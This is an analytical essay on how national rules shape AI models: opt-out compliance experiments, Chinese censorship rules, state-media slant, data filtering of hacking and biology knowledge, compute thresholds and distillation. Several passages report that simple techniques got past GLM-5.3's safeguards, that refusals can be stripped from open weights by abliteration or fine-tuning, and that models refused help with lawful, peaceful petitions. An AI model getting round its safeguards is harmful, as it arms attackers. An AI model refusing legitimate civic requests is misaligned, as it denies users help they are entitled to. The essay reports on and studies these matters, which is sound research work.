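
Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest experiment, though a small one, in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They then removed every page from websites that, as of January 2025, blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. This removed 8 percent of the text. They trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced version, each with 1.5 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training text.

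Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 percent and the compliant model 42.8 percent. The tests were not very sensitive, so these averages are weak evidence that compliance did not reduce performance. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers to each question, on which it scored 57.5 percent and the other model 52.2 percent. Without that test, the model trained on everything leads by 0.3 points. On two of the other tests, both models scored little better than someone guessing, so those tests could hardly have detected a loss.

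In more specific tests, however, the compliant model was worse at answering questions about facts from tables and lists and at rejecting false statements written to fool a language model. Fan and colleagues suspect that scientific and medical publishers supply much of the knowledge needed for the first task and that newspapers help with the second.

Complying with opt-outs hurt performance most clearly in medicine. The researchers took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and gave it another 100 billion, either with or without the medical sites that had opted out. With those sites, its score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 percent on a mix of public health and science questions. Adding opted-out news or science pages changed the biomedical score by only 0.2 points, so the medical effect is probably real. The effect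 didn't appear consistently in a model trained on far less text.

The researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers altogether, another 4 percent of the text, but the average on the ten general tests was still 42.6 percent. They attribute this partly to other websites repeating the same facts and sometimes the same articles. In the full collection, 0.35 percent of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* page, and the share was still 0.27 percent after the researchers applied the opt-outs.

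Developers lose little by complying, partly because opt-outs remove less text than publishers might expect. The *Times* can block crawlers on its own site but not on every site that copies its articles. Honouring opt-outs reduced memorisation of *Times* articles only slightly, shortening the longest passages that the model reproduced word for word by about 8 percent on average.

### A large model built on permitted data

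Losses that would matter in large models may not show up in small ones, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger attempt in *Apertus*. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained a pair of models, also called Apertus, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

The team applied opt-outs retroactively. If a website blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, they removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013, even if the site had allowed crawling at the time. They checked the million largest English domains in their data and the million largest in other languages. The opt-outs removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the tokens in other languages. The team treated a site with no accessible robots.txt file as having given permission, so pages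 by authors who never learned how to opt out stayed in the data.

The table compares the larger Apertus model with two open-weight models of about the same size. The scores, in percent, come from Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge, English | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Academic knowledge, 15 languages | 62.7 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
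| Common sense, 31 languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| School maths problems | 77.6 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Competition maths | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Short programming tasks | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

Apertus is well behind on most of these tests, and scores lower even on knowledge of Switzerland. It does better on tests of common sense in many languages, and it translates between German and Romansh, a small Swiss language, better than Llama does. The two models it is compared with date from 2024, and the best open models of late 2026 are far ahead of both.

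This cannot all be attributed to the missing data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most competing models had extra reinforcement learning, which is known to improve maths and coding. That could reasonably explain the maths scores but not the gap in academic knowledge, which already existed after pre-training. Apertus then scored 65.2 percent in English, compared with 75.9 for the corresponding Llama model and 83.3 for Qwen.

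The choice of languages may explain some of that gap, since about 40 percent of Apertus's training text is not in English. OLMo 2, an American model built mainly for English, supports this explanation. Its developers publish all their training data, and it scored 71.9 percent at the same stage with less than half as many weights as Apertus, so public data can support a better score than Apertus achieved. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opt-outs, because the two teams differed in many other choices. Meta and Alibaba don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check how much of their lead comes from books and articles that Apertus left out.

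The Apertus team also tried to prevent memorisation with a technique called Goldfish loss. During training, a model normally learns to predict every token in a passage. Goldfish loss skips a small fraction of them, the same ones each time the passage appears, so the model never learns those tokens from that passage and tends to make mistakes when reproducing it. To test this, the team added passages from old books to the training data up to 128 times each, and the models reproduced them no better than passages that were not in the training data.

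Of 10,672 test passages, the model largely memorised 22, all from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. The method chooses which tokens to skip by looking at the preceding 50 tokens, so a different line break can change the choice. If a text appears on many websites in slightly different layouts, the model can learn from one copy what it skipped in another. Hit songs also appear all over the web in many layouts, so the method is probably weakest on the kind of work over which GEMA won its copyright case in Munich, though the Apertus team tested only books.

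### Only text that anyone may use

Training only on text that is out of copyright or openly licensed is stricter than honouring opt-outs. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of such text and used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar computing budgets and trained on unlicensed text.

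This result is better than many people expected from public-domain books and government documents, but the Llama models are from 2023. It is also weak evidence that the approach would work for a frontier model, which needs far more text. The Common Pile leaves out the Munich novelist's books unless she releases them under an open licence, while Apertus leaves them out only if the sites that host them block AI crawlers.

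These results suggest that a government could require developers to honour opt-outs without making their models much worse in general, at least while opt-outs remove around 8 percent of the text. The effect on medical models would be larger. The loss of quality could also grow quickly, because more websites are blocking crawlers. The UK government cites an estimate that 79 percent of top news sites already have some protection against AI scraping. News seems easy to replace, but medical journals and programming forums might not be.

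### Do Europe's rules spread to the rest of the world?

Supporters of European regulation often argue that companies will follow Europe's rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect. It happens when Europe is too big a market to abandon and making a separate product for it costs more than following its rules worldwide. Phone makers, for instance, would rather make phones with one type of charging port than two.

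Training a model fits this theory well, because few developers would pay for a second training run just for Europe. But while a phone maker that wants European customers has to build the port Europe requires, a developer that posts weights can train one model under the laxest rules and exclude Europe in the licence, as Tencent did. Europeans can still download the model, and the developer loses very little.

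Europe's disclosure rules have spread more easily than its rules on the data itself. Authors in Brazil can also read a training summary that OpenAI or Google publishes for the EU. The UK government expects the European and Californian rules to increase disclosure worldwide, and thinks British rightsholders could benefit without a new British law. Disclosure spreads because it costs little and a company has to do it only once. However, many of the summaries so far contain little that an author could use.

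There is much less evidence that foreign developers change their training data because of European law. The best example is Apertus, whose Swiss team chose its filters partly to comply with the data provisions of the AI Act, although Switzerland is outside the EU. But Apertus is a research project on a public supercomputer, and a company that has to beat Qwen on maths tests might decide differently. According to Fan and colleagues, Apple also respects robots.txt when its crawler collects training data. That may have more to do with its reputation than with European law, since robots.txt is older than any European rule on AI.

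Other governments haven't simply copied Europe's law. Britain's government originally preferred an exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's, but dropped that preference after most respondents to its consultation rejected it. Australia decided in October 2025 not to introduce a mining exception. Japan has moved a little closer to the European approach without adopting it. According to the UK government, Japan's official guidance says the country's exception doesn't cover material that its owner restricts by technical means, including robots.txt. Some European opt-outs might therefore also apply to a developer that moved to Japan to avoid them.

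## Do the training rules of the exporting country travel with the weights?

Europe's rules on training data seem to have changed few models made outside Europe. China's rules may reach further, since Chinese companies' models account for more than half of the recorded downloads of open language models. A programmer in Nairobi who downloads Alibaba's Qwen has no duties under Chinese law, but Alibaba has to satisfy that law at home, and the model may still avoid subjects that Beijing wants chatbots in China to avoid.

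### What does China require, and of whom?

China's Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, cover a model's answers as well as its data. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must also screen for illegal content and retrain models that produce it. According to *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023), the final text dropped a provision for fines on companies that ignore correction orders. Regulators can still penalize breaches under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

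A company must also file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, the company submits its rules for labelling and vetting data, its test questions, and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model cut an answer short. CAC staff reportedly also test the model. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

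The national standard that caps illegal or "unhealthy" content at 5 percent of a data source also lists 31 criteria for a model's answers. Sample test questions, apparently from the committee that wrote the standard, suggest its priorities. One, classified under separatism, asks how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. The only sample question about biological weapons concerns accusing a country, without evidence, of developing them.

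The rules on data have had some effect. Pan and Xu cite the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign, during which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set stricter standards for web crawling. Other companies improved the filters that block sensitive content.

Pan and Xu write that the Measures require government approval of every Chinese model before release. That seems too broad, since the Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and it is hard to describe a file posted on Hugging Face for programmers abroad as such a service. So a Chinese company could probably train an uncensored model and release it only to foreigners. But it has little reason to pay for a second training run when it can post the model it already built for customers at home.

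### How often do Chinese models refuse or mislead?

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked.

The Chinese models refused far more often than the American ones, and some also gave worse answers. DeepSeek was completely wrong in about 22 percent of its Chinese-language answers, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, two other Chinese models, were wrong about 8 percent of the time, within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

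The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology alone can't explain the Chinese models' refusals. But three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June of that year.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models in a way that better isolates the effect of the political setting. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. Moonshot's Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but in the Chinese version it pointed the user to official channels.

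The four Chinese models refused most often when asked to help people organise. They refused 60 percent of requests that involved mobilising others, compared with 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

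The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also examined what models say when they do answer. It asked them 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, and counted how often the answers agreed with misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for DeepSeek V3.1.

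The table shows Pan and Xu's refusal rates, Liu and colleagues' results on activism, and CAISI's rates for DeepSeek V3.1.

| What the figure counts | Language | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of questions on Chinese politics | Chinese | 10% to 60% | 0% to 3% |
| Refusals to help with activism in China | English | 86% | 23% |
| Refusals to help with the same activism in a foreign democracy | English | 24% | 0% |
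| Answers that repeat misleading party claims | English | 5% | 2% to 3% |
| Answers that repeat misleading party claims | Chinese | 12% | 2% to 3% |

CAISI has a political interest in the result, and its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." Its figures for V3.1 are less dramatic than the announcement, since only 5 percent of the English answers repeated a misleading claim.

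CAISI found higher rates in a later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, but it had expanded its question set by then, so the rates aren't comparable with those for V3.1. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. On these results, a Chinese speaker in Vancouver would see party claims in Kimi's answers much more often than a Spanish speaker in Mexico City would.

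No comparable rate exists for GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards, but not political content.

The studies seem to disagree about the effect of language. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English for every model, though the difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models' refusal rate in English was 62 points higher for activism in China than for activism abroad, but in Chinese the difference was only about 20 points.

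This is partly because the models deflected more in Chinese. They gave vague or heavily qualified replies, without openly refusing, in 23 percent of their Chinese answers on politics, compared with 2 percent in English. A regulator who tested an imported model only in English, or who counted only refusals, could be quite wrong about it.

### Training data, post-training or a filter on the server

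A developer can restrict a chatbot by changing its training data, by teaching the finished model to decline certain questions, or by running a filter on its server that blocks answers. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the effects of the first two but not the filter.

Many of the refusal rates above don't separate the model's own refusals from blocks by the company's filters. Pan and Xu queried at least some of the models through the companies' own paid APIs, and Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's content review as refusals. Some of the 86 percent may therefore come from filters that a hospital in Lyon running its own copy wouldn't encounter.

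Liu and colleagues also tested two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta. Together these refused 37 percent of the requests set in China and 22 percent of the others. The researchers take this as a sign that the restriction is partly in the weights, but the sign is weak because the average doesn't show which model was responsible for the difference.

Tests on downloaded copies are more convincing. CEIAS reports that the study R1dacted found censorship in copies of DeepSeek R1 that researchers ran themselves. Colville and colleagues put the same questions to the plain Kimi K2 Thinking model, run on Hugging Face's servers without internet access, and to the chatbot version on Moonshot's international website.

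The plain model kept close to the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website's chatbot, which could search the internet, gave balanced answers on some of these subjects, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others it began to answer from international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. Moonshot had filed with the CAC an algorithm that blocks "illegal and harmful information," which probably explains the interruptions.

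The filter stayed on Moonshot's server, but the downloadable model was more partisan than the website version. Colville and colleagues think this is because the downloadable model had no internet access and fell back on its training. The website version had also received extra training, which could explain some of the difference, and each question was asked only three times.

Post-training is probably the main cause of the refusals. If the models refused because censors had kept a subject out of their training data, they should understand it poorly. But when Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to judge whether each request involved organising people, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified 95 percent of the political criticism as involving no organising. In the main experiment, Chinese models had refused to help with 42 percent of such criticism.

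Changes between versions of Qwen suggest the same thing. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, while Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. It seems unlikely that Alibaba's newer and larger model contained less of the relevant information.

Pan and Xu offer one clue about the role of the law. ChatGLM, released before the Measures took effect, refused 10 percent of their questions in Chinese, while the three later Chinese models each refused at least 32 percent. But ChatGLM is only one model, and the academic group that built it may have been less cautious. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

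### State media in everybody's training data

Training data seems to matter more for slant, meaning which facts and opinions an answer favours. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of that part, shared long passages with those articles, roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

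The researchers then further trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data, on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted news articles, it gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. Ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model answered that China is a democratic country.

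Scripted articles also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some characters or word fragments with Chinese. They affected English answers less. Kimi showed a similar pattern in CAISI's test, with far more party claims in Chinese than in English, so training data may explain part of its slant.

However, the slant isn't necessarily an effect of China's rules on AI training. The scripted articles are on the web because the government controls newspapers, and any developer who collects Chinese web pages picks them up. Censors had also removed many posts about protests before AI companies began to crawl the web. The 5 percent limit on illegal content may therefore exclude little that a Chinese developer would otherwise have used. To measure its effect, somebody would have to train two models that differ only in whether the developer applied the limit, and nobody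 seems to have done so.

### Can importers train the politics out?

An importer can change the model. CAISI notes that users can remove the refusals from any open-weight model they host themselves, for instance by editing the weights with a method called "abliteration." Soon after DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, developers posted "uncensored" copies. The American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version that answered questions the original avoided.

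An uncensored model may still be slanted. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) tested uncensored copies on local computers, along with R1 on Hugging Face's servers and in DeepSeek's app. In all three, it found the Chinese government's methods of guiding opinion, such as stressing approved facts and leaving out others. The local copies were smaller versions of R1, so the result provides little evidence of how well a thorough retraining like Perplexity's worked.

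This is roughly what one would expect if refusals come mainly from post-training and slant comes partly from the data. Abliteration can make a model talk about Xinjiang, but it doesn't add any information on the subject.

Companies that build on Chinese models often don't try to change the models' politics. Colville and colleagues tested a model from Abeja, a Japanese company that builds on Qwen2.5 and has received 100 million yen in government grants to develop AI. Asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations and then gave the Chinese government's denial. One answer included the sentence "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." When a question used only the Japanese name for a disputed group of islands, the model mentioned Japan's occupation of them. When the question also included the Chinese name,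 the model answered that the islands had been Chinese territory since ancient times.

NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims that uses DeepSeek's V3 model, gave a balanced answer to at least one sensitive question in English, but it seemed to revert to DeepSeek's positions when users wrote in Chinese or made typing errors in certain sensitive questions. Colville and colleagues also found similar patterns in models that companies in California and Germany had built on DeepSeek. They tested models from ten companies, including these adaptations, and found some official guidance in all of them. Their definition of guidance includes answers that merely play down criticism, so not every case is alarming.

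Abeja wants its model to work offline in factories and offices, where few people will ask about Xinjiang. The politics matter more in a school, a newsroom or a search engine. A company in one of these fields could give the model access to reliable news sources, which may cost less than retraining it. The chatbot on Moonshot's website gave better answers on some subjects when it had such access, though a slanted selection of sources would presumably have made its answers worse.

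Retraining might not take much text either. If 6,400 articles can make Llama more favourable to Beijing, a similar number of independent articles might move Qwen the other way. Waight and colleagues didn't test this, and a model that has already learned from far more Chinese text may be harder to shift. The importer's own law could also make retraining harder. British copyright law, for instance, makes it more expensive to undo the effects of Chinese censorship by fine-tuning on newspaper articles.

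### The biases of models trained elsewhere

Choosing an American model avoids most of the refusals but not all of the slant. Waight and colleagues put political questions about China to American models in both Chinese and English. Judges who didn't know which answer came from the Chinese prompt found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance. An AI judge chose the Chinese answer to the China questions 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus.

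Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in 37 other countries where at least 70 percent of a language's speakers live. GPT and Claude models tended to describe governments with little press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and the countries differ in many other ways. But if the explanation is right, these governments got this result by controlling what people published in their languages, and did not need to regulate OpenAI's training.

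American models also refuse more when the subject is China. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, they refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Claude and GPT refused questions about political figures more often in Chinese than in other languages. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. Some of these refusals may be harmless, since the researchers sometimes counted a model saying it didn't know a person as a refusal.

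Influence also runs in the other direction. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A Chinese open-weight model can therefore acquire behaviors from an American one, including behaviors that American companies introduced for legal reasons.

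Rules that protect authors might make the slant worse. Waight and colleagues point out that state media often has no paywall, while independent publishers increasingly restrict access to their work. A developer who respects every opt-out, as European law intends, could lose much of the independent reporting on a country and keep the government's version. Fan and colleagues tested models trained without news sites, but their tests weren't designed to detect political slant.

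## Can limits on dangerous data or training methods hold in one country alone?

Keeping a capability out of circulation is the hardest aim for a national rule on data, training methods or compute, because people can choose among models published anywhere. That choice helps a school that dislikes the politics of a Chinese model, but it also helps a criminal who wants to break into hospital networks and needs only one capable model to help him.

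### One publisher is enough

Suppose 15 developers around the world could each train a model that makes such break-ins easy, and each has a 10 percent chance of publishing the weights within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 79 percent. If a country with five of these developers forbids the training and all five obey, the chance falls to 65 percent. If 13 of the 15 stopped, it would still be 19 percent.

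Under a copyright rule, compliance by five of 15 developers would prevent about a third of the copying, but in this example it reduces the danger by less than a fifth. The figures are invented, and real developers watch each other, so one release might embolden the rest, or one bad attack might make them all cautious.

In August 2026 the Chinese lab Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

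In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's controls between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but AISI had a similar experience with an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task and then answered after a few repeat attempts. Better refusals wouldn't have lasted long, since users can remove them from open weights.

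### What does filtering the data remove?

Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data to keep the model from learning it. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the open release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with the material included and 33.3 percent for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

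The filtering therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement over K3, but it doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5 to 19 percent. A long attack gives the model more chances to fail. If an attack needed ten such tasks to succeed in a row, with no retries, the unfiltered model would complete it 37 percent of the time and the released one 12 percent. Real attackers can retry, so the true difference is probably smaller.

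Moonshot also tested a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent. Releasing the unfiltered version of Moonshot's model would have raised the best score among open models by 4.8 points, so the filtering kept at most that much capability, as measured by this test, out of circulation. Moonshot acted voluntarily. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that fears of AI-powered hacking were growing at the time. A Chinese law requiring the same filtering from every Chinese developer would have achieved more because it would also have covered DeepSeek.

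Moonshot's figures don't show whether a hacker could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested that question carefully for biology. It trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them it first removed text related to biological threats. A program searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. The stricter filter dropped every document the program flagged, about 8 percent of the total. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

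To measure the effect without handling real weapons information, the researchers used questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for it. Always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46 percent of the time, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer without reading them. On a version where the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably decline.

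O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects, which took 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips. The filtered models resisted relearning it throughout. Safeguards added after pre-training had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning, and even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid them. So filtering lasts far longer than those safeguards, although the researchers acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't much and that anyone able to fine-tune a model could cheaply keep going.

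Filtering doesn't help when a user pastes in a passage containing the answer, because a filtered model uses it about as well as any other model. The researchers got better results by adding a post-training safeguard that scrambles the model's handling of the subject, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. They argue that the model adds little in such cases, since a person who can find the right document with a search tool could have read it without the model. This seems less convincing for documents that need an expert to interpret them, since interpretation is much of what a capable model offers.

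The experiment also used small models. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, more than 400 times as many as these models, and a larger model may be better at working out what its developer left out.

Biological facts may be an unusually good target for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking probably falls between the two, because much of it is ordinary programming skill applied to somebody else's software. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model shares its pre-trained base with GLM-5.2, all its gains came from post-training, and its hacking ability grew "faster than we expected." Z.ai let it practise security tasks in controlled environments. A law on pre-training data would not have covered that practice.

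### Locking up the data at its source

A government worried about biological threats could ban developers from training on the most sensitive data, or it could keep the data from reaching them, as the proposal in *Science* on pathogen data would do.

Suppose a university in Norland produces a dataset on a dangerous pathogen. If Norland only bans training on it, the university can still post it online. Developers in other countries can then train on it, and anyone can use it to fine-tune a downloaded model whose original training data was filtered. If Norland instead requires the university to keep the data in a repository open only to vetted researchers, none of these people gets it, and Norland doesn't have to claim authority over foreign companies. Because an access rule controls the copy at home, it is one of the few national rules that can limit what people abroad do without other countries'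 cooperation.

The filtering experiment supports this approach, since O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bottleneck for anyone trying to undo a filter. The stand-in dataset they used for fine-tuning contains 24,453 documents, and its creators spent more than $200,000 on it and related tests. Someone without access to real hazardous data would need expert help to assemble a substitute, which could be harder still. Access control also helps with the other weakness, because a user can't paste a passage into the prompt if nobody has published it. How much effort a usable dataset would take is unknown, and the researchers leave that question to future work.

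A single laboratory abroad can also undermine access rules by producing similar data and posting it, and Norland can't recall data that is already public. But the number of laboratories that can do such experiments is presumably far smaller than the number of people who can download a file, so an agreement among the laboratories is easier to imagine. Access rules also burden scientists. A virologist at a small university without the right contacts might wait months for data that she can now download in a minute, which is a good reason to keep the restricted set narrow.

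### What the compute thresholds do

Compute is easier for a government to measure than the contents of a dataset. The EU requires a provider whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train to notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and requires a developer to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

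Neither law bans any particular capability. A developer can train a model that is excellent at hacking, complete the required paperwork and publish the weights, though in Europe it would also have to show that it had reduced the risk. The EU duties also apply to a Chinese developer that posts such weights for Europeans, but the Commission would have the usual difficulty punishing a developer with no assets or business there.

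The thresholds may also miss capable models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high. His account would put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below California's threshold, although the state might still require a framework from the company because of a larger model. Some or all of these models may exceed the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower.

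Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. If so, the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year. Suppose a hacking ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today and the compute needed halves every year. After two years a developer could reach it with 10^26 operations, and California's law would no longer apply. Lowering the threshold would cover models with that ability again, but also many harmless ones.

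The United States has a compute rule with more force abroad because it controls the sale of the chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, for example by renting them (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Unlike a limit on American training runs, this rule slows foreign developers directly.

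Chip controls may push developers toward methods that need less compute. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted toward compression and more efficient ways of fine-tuning and running models. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had made to comply with the 2022 controls. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift, since AI developers everywhere want cheaper models. But to the extent they did, they helped make compute a worse measure of capability.

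### Who can stop a model from learning from another?

In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. Seth (2026) reported in July, in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, that Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for the shrinking American lead and asked for tighter export controls. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable model.

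The company whose model is copied can act most directly, by closing suspicious accounts and changing what its service reveals. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic introduced a feature in October that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Developers have less control over conversations that ordinary customers sell. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers these purchases much harder to stop than direct copying.

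In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains them. The United States may find it easiest to enforce a rule against those firms because they are located there. Punishing the buyer is harder because a distillation law would need a Chinese court or ministry to act against a Chinese company. Beijing instead warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese developers.

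The US government's other main tool is the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. Zhou reported that, as of mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but it wouldn't remove Kimi from anybody's computer or stop Americans from downloading it.

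Congress has considered going further. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and Entity List sanctions, arguing that they would allow more time to develop American models safely. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate bill that would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance against such copying. Guidance may help American companies defend themselves, but it can't bind foreign ones.

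Stopping distillation would matter most if it passed on dangerous skills, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Kimi K3 was good at general tasks but much worse at exploiting software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. If so, Anthropic's control over its own service also limited what a model trained on those answers could learn.

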